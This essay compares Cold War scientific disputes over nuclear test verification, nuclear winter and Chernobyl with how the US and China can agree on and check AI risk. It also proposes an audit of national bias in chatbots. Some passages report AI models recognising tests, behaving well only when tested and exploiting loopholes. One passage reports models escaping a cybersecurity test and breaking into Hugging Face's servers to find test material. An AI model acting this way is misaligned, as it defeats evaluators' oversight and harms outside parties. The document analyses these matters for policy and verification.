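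Much of the gap arose because the two sides trusted different readings. For a 22-kiloton test, the Soviet side wanted to leave out two Californian stations and all those between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, and calculated an average magnitude of 5.1. The Americans kept every reading and got 4.8. The two sides also argued about whether a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. American theorists said this might weaken the signal 300-fold, while one Soviet scientist suggested that the cavity might strengthen the signal.

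Every scientist at the 1959 talks took his own country's side. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to disagree. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of arms control, defended the cavity theory even though it made a test ban harder to get. National loyalty therefore doesn't fully explain the split. The new data came from American explosions and American instruments, so the Soviet scientists could dispute the analysis but could not repeat the tests.

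### How large were the Soviet tests?

In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which let them sign a treaty without settling the scientific dispute. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic stations around the world can easily detect an explosion that large, so the dispute shifted to how accurately they could measure its size.

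American analysts estimated Soviet yields with a formula based largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries waves better, so the same explosion looks bigger there. For example, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

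In 1977 a US Air Force review panel recommended a correction for this bias, but only about half as large as the data suggested. If Kazakhstan differed from Nevada as much as Alaska did, an uncorrected estimate would make a test there look 3.75 times its true size. Because the scale is logarithmic, half the correction would divide that estimate by only the square root of 3.75, so a legal 150-kiloton test would still look like 290 kilotons (150 × √3.75).

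From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. American seismologists outside the government disagreed. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, according to the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute. Those who alleged cheating put the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons.

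Measurements near the Soviet site could narrow the disagreement. American university researchers began to collect them in July 1986, when they set up the first of three seismic stations in Kazakhstan under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that Soviet staff would run the stations day to day, American foundations paid most of the American costs, and a computer link would let the two sides exchange some of the data. The plan also included three matching stations near the Nevada site.

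The Soviet Union had suspended testing at the time, so the stations at first recorded background noise and earthquakes. These readings could still help show how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The US government had proposed a station at Obninsk, in Russia, in 1979, but by the time the Soviet Union accepted, the United States had tightened its export controls because of the war in Afghanistan and would not supply the equipment.

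The American and Soviet governments measured each other's explosions in 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Reagan administration distrusted seismic estimates and preferred a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American treaty violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs gave 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. For the test in Kazakhstan, *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated 118 kilotons using four stations within about 750 kilometres.

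In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, which let outsiders check their seismic estimates. For four of the explosions, estimates based on readings from Norway were within 30% of the published yields, about the accuracy that Washington claimed for CORRTEX. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped its charge of "likely" Soviet violations of the 1974 treaty, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September. But Ringdal (1989) noted that seismic methods still couldn't reliably distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one of similar size.

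Van der Vink and Paine blame the long delay on presidents who wanted to keep testing and used scientific uncertainty as an excuse. They were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* records that he had earlier helped win a House vote to stop funding tests above one kiloton. But they also quote a former Reagan defence official who wrote that some colleagues liked CORRTEX, which works only if the tester lets inspectors drill a hole beside the bomb, because it was useless for policing a complete ban.

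### Nuclear winter and the charge of propaganda

Nobody can observe the climate after a nuclear war, so scientists could compare only models. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed that smoke from burning cities and forests would block sunlight. In 1983 Carl Sagan and other American scientists calculated that the cooling could be severe, and named it nuclear winter. Sagan also described it to the American public in a magazine article, which drew criticism from other scientists and from conservatives, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

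Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy's Computing Center, presented their own model in 1983. Soviet officials said it had independently confirmed the American result. Goure's *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986) rejects this claim. The report is a hostile source, since the US Defense Nuclear Agency paid for it, but it gives specific reasons.

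The Soviet scientists had taken the size of the war, the fires and the smoke from Western papers. They had also confused the light that smoke absorbs with the total that it absorbs and scatters, which made the smoke's optical depth, a measure of how much light it blocks, about three times too high. Stenchikov and an East German colleague reduced the model's optical depth from 7 to 2.2 in 1985. If smoke only absorbs light, the share that gets straight through is e^−τ, where τ is the optical depth, so the correction raised the light reaching the ground from about 0.1% to about 11%.

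The Soviet model did add to the original American study, which was one-dimensional. It simulated the whole atmosphere, if crudely, and later allowed the smoke to move. It therefore tested what the smoke would do, but not how much smoke there would be. Soviet scientists might have helped estimate the amount too, but they didn't provide any of the data Sagan had requested on particles from Soviet nuclear tests and smoke from large fires.

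Soviet scientists took part in an international review of the environmental effects of nuclear war, organised by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, which held meetings in several countries and reported in 1985 and 1986. When the Computing Center in Moscow submitted a long study of the ecological consequences, based on the old, exaggerated temperatures, Western scientists criticised it so heavily that the committee gave it little weight. Soviet scientists also disagreed among themselves. At a meeting with American colleagues in Moscow in 1984, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko said that the research had involved too much duplication and that the conclusions were not yet final.

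American scientists then lowered the estimates of how far temperatures would fall. Soviet newspapers reported in July 1986 that the predicted drop had gone from about 25°C to between 11°C and 14°C, and suggested that the Pentagon had ordered the change.

There is good evidence that Soviet officials used the theory of nuclear winter as propaganda. Even after Stenchikov's correction, Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Academy, wrote that temperatures would fall by 30°C to 50°C. State media said much more about the theory to foreigners than to Soviet citizens. When scientists discussed it in Leningrad in May 1984, TASS covered the meeting in detail in English, but *Pravda* and *Izvestia* did not mention it. Soviet military and civil defence publications ignored the subject.

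A more serious accusation is that the KGB invented the theory of nuclear winter. Ridley, a commentator, repeats a former Soviet intelligence officer's story that Soviet scientists knew the theory was ridiculous and that the KGB fed it to the Western peace movement. The KGB is unlikely to have invented it, because Crutzen and Birks published before the Soviet model existed and the Soviet scientists borrowed Western figures.

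The central finding, that smoke from a large nuclear war could cool the climate dangerously, held up despite being called propaganda, but the most extreme temperature estimates did not. Scientists still study the effect, including for smaller regional wars. The hardest question in 1984 was how much soot a war would produce, and agreement among models can't settle it.

### What the Soviet Union told Vienna about Chernobyl

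After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, foreign scientists could measure the fallout in their own countries, but the Soviet state held the reactor's records. In August, Soviet experts presented an account of the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) praised their "frank and open presentation".

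The Soviet experts described how the Chernobyl accident unfolded and estimated that about 50 million curies of radioactive material had escaped, give or take 50%, not counting gases such as xenon. They reported 31 deaths and 203 cases of acute radiation sickness. They also admitted that the reactor's design was dangerous at low power, because more steam in the reactor made the nuclear reaction speed up. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported this to American readers that month. But the Soviet experts put most of the blame on operators who had broken the rules.

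The Soviet experts didn't reveal that a flaw in the control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction, meant an emergency shutdown could increase the power. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators had pulled a rod all the way out, 1.25 metres of water remained in its channel beneath the graphite. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite does, so when the rod came down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the reactor briefly sped up. At the rods' top speed of 0.4 metres a second, the graphite would take about three seconds to travel the 1.25 metres. The experts had calculated that the power rose to 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds.

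The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains how the flaw in the rods became known. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered it in 1983, and the chief designer told other plants and promised changes, but never made them. The Soviet experts didn't mention the flaw in Vienna, but they provided data on rod positions and power distribution. When analysts abroad used these data to reconstruct the accident, some found that steam alone could not easily explain such a rapid rise in power, so they looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to publicly suggest the rods as a cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, although the official Soviet report there still blamed the operators.

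A new Soviet commission reopened the question of what caused the Chernobyl accident in 1990. Its chairman told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's designers and scientific supervisors had refused to hand over diagnostic data. In 1992 the IAEA moved much of the blame from the staff to the reactor's design and the Soviet safety system. It also corrected false information it had accepted in 1986. For example, the Soviet experts had said the rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed.

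The agency still thought the operators had acted badly, and said the exact trigger might never be known. Anatoly Dyatlov, a former deputy chief engineer at the plant, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International to dispute parts of the new account as well. He had a personal stake in who was blamed, but he had told the IAEA about one alleged error as early as 1987.

Secrecy had also kept facts from Soviet engineers. The Chernobyl operators didn't know what had caused an earlier accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad, and their manuals did not warn that the control rods could make an emergency worse. Western radio reached tens of millions of Soviet listeners in 1986, but broadcasters couldn't report the flaw in the rods until analysts abroad had worked it out.

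### Did the experts or the politicians lead?

In political science, an epistemic community is a network of experts who share ways of judging evidence and want policy to follow from it. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to the origins of nuclear arms control. In *The paradox of state strength* (online 2009), Matthew Evangelista argues that an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in changing Soviet policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran also credit scientists with an important role, but all three took part and might be expected to hold that view.

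Political interest explains much of the timing. Von Hippel (2013) writes that Velikhov advised Gorbachev, who already wanted to end the arms race. The American seismologists needed Soviet permission to work in Kazakhstan, and under another leader they might not have got it. In 1963, governments that wanted a treaty left the unresolved question out of it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration kept alleging violations after seismologists had explained why the Soviet tests looked too large.

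Political leaders largely decided when scientists could make their measurements, but politics doesn't explain why the scientists reached one answer rather than another. The Soviet government had good reason to hide the flaw in the control rods, yet foreign analysts worked it out from data the government had released for another purpose. American scientists lowered the estimates for nuclear winter even though many of them opposed the arms race. Once made, the measurements limited what either side could plausibly say.

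The kind of access experts had to data mattered more than the number of experts. In 1959 both delegations included leading seismologists, yet they failed to agree on how to interpret one country's data. By 1990 each side had measured the other's explosions, and scientists in Norway could check the published yields. In Vienna in 1986, by contrast, the experts had only the information the Soviet delegation gave them, and they approved an explanation that they later had to correct. Scientific panels, including those that now assess AI, face the same risk if they rely on data that governments or companies choose to provide.

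No study has directly compared the scientists with the broadcasters, and the two groups reached different audiences. Western radio gave millions of Soviet listeners a second account of events within hours, and surveys on the Korean airliner suggest that it changed what many of them believed. The scientists took years and mostly influenced officials and other scientists. Accurate seismic measurements seem to have moved the Soviet public less than an accident did in 1989, when two underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air and a popular movement to close the Kazakh test site followed.

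Experts had one advantage over foreign broadcasts in establishing shared facts, because each side could see what the other had accepted. When Soviet engineers acknowledged the control-rod effect at an international conference, both sides publicly accepted the same claim and could hold each other to it. A Soviet listener who believed the BBC, by contrast, could not know whether the Kremlin privately believed it too. However, the Soviet commission complained in 1991 that no scientific organisation in the country had yet published a full, well-supported explanation of the Chernobyl accident, and that the public remained deeply suspicious of the surviving reactors.

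## What the blocs agree on about AI risk and how each can check it

American and Chinese scientists already agree on a good deal about the dangers of AI, but neither government can measure what goes on inside the other country's AI companies. American and Soviet scientists, by contrast, largely settled their argument over the size of nuclear tests once each side measured the other's explosions.

Two countries can agree about a danger at four levels. Their experts, leaders and publics may each accept a claim, and each country may also know that the other accepts it, which makes the claim a shared fact. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another. For example, two governments could each privately believe that AI might escape human control and still race to develop it, because each thinks the other isn't worried.

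### One claim at four levels

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves differently when tested, its developers could miss dangerous abilities before they release it.

Agreements that rely on testing are less reliable if models can recognise a test and behave well during it. Suppose half of the models submitted for a test are dangerous, the test catches 90% of those, and every safe model passes. A model that passes then has a 9% chance of being dangerous (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the chance rises to about 35% (0.275 ÷ 0.775). A government should then trust both its rival's test results and its own much less.

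Experts on both sides accept something close to this claim. Chinese scientists advised on Bengio's report. In July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and declared that some AI systems could already undermine their developers' safety measures.

Leaders have been less specific. The nearest official Chinese statement, from a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, is that traditional assessments struggle to predict what advanced AI agents can do. That is a point about forecasting, and a model could be hard to predict without changing its behaviour for a test. At their two meetings that autumn, Presidents Trump and Xi spoke publicly about guardrails and human control, which are much broader subjects.

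Even less is known about the public. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and found that about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans, so concern varies widely even between allies. Pew did not survey people in China or Russia, and general concern doesn't show whether people have heard that models may recognise when they are being tested.

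Bengio's report is public, so scientists in both countries can see that their counterparts accept the claim. The two governments don't have that assurance about each other.

The blocs have come closer to agreeing on the facts of a related incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a cybersecurity test. Researchers had relaxed the models' safeguards but had not given them direct internet access. The models got online through a security flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its servers. *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website within days, compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

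Zhong Yan accepted OpenAI's account in full but blamed the United States, arguing that its market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. The two sides can agree on what happened without agreeing on who was at fault. OpenAI's account was probably easier to accept because it embarrassed the company.

### Who stands behind the expert reports

The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. China was one of those countries, but the United States and Russia were not.

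Bengio and colleagues state that the nominated panel members gave only technical feedback and that the report doesn't necessarily represent any government's views. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none of the Chinese developers, which know most about Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute and a Canadian research institute provided the secretariat, so a suspicious official in Beijing could call the report a Western document with Chinese advisers.

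The UN has its own scientific panel, which might carry more weight in countries that distrust Western institutions. But according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has also co-chaired the UN panel. Yao and the Canada-based scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised on Bengio's report and took part in the Shanghai dialogue. These bodies are useful because their members know one another, but three statements from overlapping groups are weaker evidence of a consensus than three from separate groups. Scientists who think the danger is exaggerated may also be less likely to attend.

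Chinese commentators cite some of the same experts as Americans do. Zhong Yan cites Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes human control completely, but also reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears come largely from projecting human behaviour onto machines. Chinese readers of that commentary met much the same argument as Americans.

### What Chinese officials have said

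The *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (16 November 2026), states that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", usually meaning a period when AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his view but cautions that the essay may express the journal's own opinion and doesn't call for AI development to slow down. It adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The threat to human survival is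 explicit either way, but this warning takes up one sentence in a long essay, much of which is about other dangers.

The table compares the dangers in that essay with the main risk headings of Bengio's report.

| Danger | *International AI Safety Report* | *Qiushi* essay |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and faked content | Yes | Yes, including faked recordings of politicians |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, including attacks on water and power systems |
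| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | No |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | No |
| Military use | No separate heading | Yes |
| Unequal access to AI | No separate heading | Yes |

The gaps don't necessarily reflect disagreement. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260, does cover the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons, and Bengio's team deliberately limited its subject to risks from the most capable systems. The dispute is over remedies. Qing Yuan blames export controls and exclusive groups of states for destroying trust, and says rivalry has stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

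Official Chinese statements on AI risk changed during the year, or at least different officials stressed different things. In September, after several American researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed such talk as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). According to the column, Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. But later that month, Xi told reporters at the White House that AI must always remain "under human control".

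These positions are compatible if Chinese officials take the danger seriously but distrust the people proposing a slowdown. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes resistance among Chinese officials and scepticism, but not outright rejection, among Chinese technology and policy specialists. It finds a similar reaction in the United States.

### What Trump has said

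The American position changed more, and faster. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Ten days later, just before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position. Hours later Xi called for human control, which suggested that China's position was different.

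Roytburg reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that week for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first AI dialogue. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Prescott (2026) argues in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the leaders chose ceremony over action. That seems a fair description of the public event, but the notification proposal was a concrete step that could help establish shared facts.

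In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

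China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, jacquesthibs notes. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leaders may well have agreed, but an understanding that only one side has described in public is hard to rely on as a shared fact, because the other side can later deny it or define it differently.

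Each country's AI models therefore can't be assumed to repeat a fixed national position. Training data drawn from American news in these three months would include the same president's claims that AI risk is a hoax and that it needs joint guardrails.

Russia's official statements have focused on a different danger. Putin warned about foreign AI models that pass on "alien values", and the planned Russian test would compare a model's answers with approved ones. A model could pass this test and still be able to break into a company's servers. Russian officials may also worry about loss of control, but the test would not detect it.

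### How warnings reach the other side's public

American warnings reached Chinese readers quickly. On 8 September the news site Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later the website of a Chinese state newspaper carried a summary from *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of the summary, which mentioned that the researchers did not think the threat was imminent.

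This is very different from how Soviet state media covered the Korean airliner, when they withheld the main fact for a week. The Chinese government doesn't seem to treat AI risk as a forbidden subject, and warnings from inside American companies can even be useful to it, as Zhong Yan's commentary shows. Criticism of Chinese companies might not circulate as freely. If a Chinese model were reported to have escaped from a test, the coverage in Chinese media would show whether they treat Chinese and American incidents alike.

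### What outsiders can check about American companies

The most important disputed facts may be how fast AI is improving and whether AI itself is causing the acceleration. If AI does much of the research that produces the next model, governments could have less time to react than they expect.

METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced models, examined this at Anthropic over 11 weeks from August to October 2026. Its staff saw internal data on training and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell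 to 1.4 times.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted evidence. It reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

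The public and private versions of a company's account can also differ in emphasis. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

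METR's access did have some value for people who will never see the data, because an evaluator that publishes criticism of a company is more believable when it agrees with that company. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too broad. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

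A reader in Beijing would find the result harder to accept, since believing it means trusting an American organisation that saw what an American company chose to show it. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report, which would help American lawmakers but not the Chinese government.

### What outsiders can check about Chinese companies

Chinese developers are more open about their finished models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 all have public weights, which *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) contrasts with the closed models of some leading American firms. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so running it takes a lot of computing equipment, but a well-funded laboratory in either country can test it without asking Moonshot for access.

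Researchers in Beijing and Washington could load the same open-weight Chinese model, run the same experiment and see whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. They couldn't do this with a closed American model, which its developer can change at any time and doesn't offer in China. The easiest evidence for the two sides to share may therefore come from Chinese models, although American companies have issued the most prominent warnings.

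Public weights reveal little about a company's unreleased models, its training data or how much of its research AI carries out. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. A downloaded model wouldn't show how far either company had got, so an outside evaluator would need internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic.

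### Why secrecy may divide the blocs more than slanted answers

A slanted chatbot can mislead someone about a public fact, but that person can still check it elsewhere. For example, a Chinese official who gets an evasive answer about the Hugging Face incident can read OpenAI's account, *Qiushi*'s website or another model's answer. But no chatbot can supply the evidence that Anthropic redacted unless someone leaks it.

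Rivalry also makes the most relevant facts the hardest to publish. Evidence of what is speeding up research at Anthropic could help governments judge the danger, but it could also help a competitor speed up. Without such evidence, each side is likely to be suspicious of the other. Officials in Washington and Beijing may each assume that the other country's companies are moving faster than they admit.

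Secrecy doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Publishing everything would at least give both sides the same evidence, but they might then disagree about what it means, as happened with seismic readings in 1959.

Information about incidents should be easier to share than research methods. OpenAI could describe how its models reached Hugging Face's servers without explaining how it had trained them. Qing Yuan complains that countries lack common rules for disclosing software flaws, and that this delayed the response in 2026, when the same defects in open AI models harmed companies in dozens of countries. Bessent's notification proposal addresses a similar problem. The two governments appear to have compatible aims here, though a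 channel between officials wouldn't by itself inform scientists or the public.

### An audit of answers about AI risk

The audits described earlier mostly concerned wars, Chinese politics and public figures, so they can't show whether American, Chinese and Russian models describe AI risk differently. The gaps they found may not appear on this topic. China doesn't discourage talk of losing control of AI the way it discourages talk of Tiananmen, and Russia's Alice, which Yandex built on the Chinese model Qwen, might give much the same answers as a Chinese model.

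An audit could use 100 pairs of questions that differ only in the country of the company they mention. One pair might be about whether a developer's published tests are enough to show that its model is safe, with an American developer in one question and a Chinese developer in the other. Researchers would put each question to two models from each of the three countries, five times each in English, Chinese and Russian. This would produce 18,000 answers (6 models × 3 languages × 200 questions × 5 repeats).

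About half the pairs should have answers that researchers can check against documents, such as whether a company publishes its weights or has reported an incident. The rest could cover disputed matters such as the chance of losing control of AI, for which a good answer would give the range of expert opinion. Researchers should score the two kinds separately, because a model that rates the danger lower than Hinton does isn't making a factual error. Judges from each country should score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers should also run the questions with and without web search, since a model's training may not have covered recent events.

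With 100 questions, a share close to one half has a standard error of about 5 percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 10 points. Asking each question five times doesn't make up for having only 100 questions.

Pairing the questions helps the researchers detect favouritism. Suppose a model acknowledges a risk for only one of the two countries in 30 pairs, 20 times for the rival's company and 10 times for its own. The gap of 10 points has a standard error of about 5.4, so it could be due to chance. If the split were 25 to 5, the gap would be 20 points, nearly four times its standard error. The audit could therefore detect a large national bias but would probably miss a small one.

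### Would divergent answers prevent an agreement?

One argument is that chatbots giving different accounts of AI risk would make a treaty harder to reach, because leaders need public support for costly limits on AI. If Chinese users learned from their chatbots that only American models were dangerous, and American users learned the reverse, each public might see a treaty as a concession to the side at fault. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the chatbots differ in this way, and the argument also assumes that they change people's beliefs despite everything else people read. Trump's statements also changed within weeks, too fast for a slow shift in public belief to explain.

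For technical claims, negotiators can largely rely on their own experts instead of chatbots, since Chinese and American scientists already read the same papers and attend some of the same meetings. Those experts are less help in judging the pace of progress, because people outside an AI company often lack the evidence. Officials and their staff also use AI to draft and summarise documents, so a model's slant could reach a negotiating brief without anyone asking it about politics.

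A bigger obstacle may be that each side dismisses the other's warnings as a ploy. Beijing sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Other countries have a similar suspicion. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

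The suspicion has some basis. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and the largest companies could most easily afford the extensive testing that OpenAI and Anthropic propose. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but argues that it shouldn't be a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China. Still, a claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it. Soviet officials exploited research on nuclear winter for propaganda, yet the central finding of that research held up.

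Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that China must become "properly scared" of AI. An American campaign to frighten China could easily backfire, much as reports about Solidarity failed to win over Soviet listeners who felt threatened by the movement. It would be harder to dismiss Chinese scientists who find dangerous behaviour in a Chinese model as agents of a rival, or an American company that reports its own failure, as OpenAI did in July.

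Both sides have suggested starting small. *Qiushi*'s website proposed low-sensitivity projects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust before harder talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that countries could begin by banning the use of AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's commitments. Disaster relief would be easier to agree on, but neither government would learn much from it about the other's most advanced models. Amodei's plan would eventually require that knowledge, and Anthropic's redactions show how difficult it would be to get.
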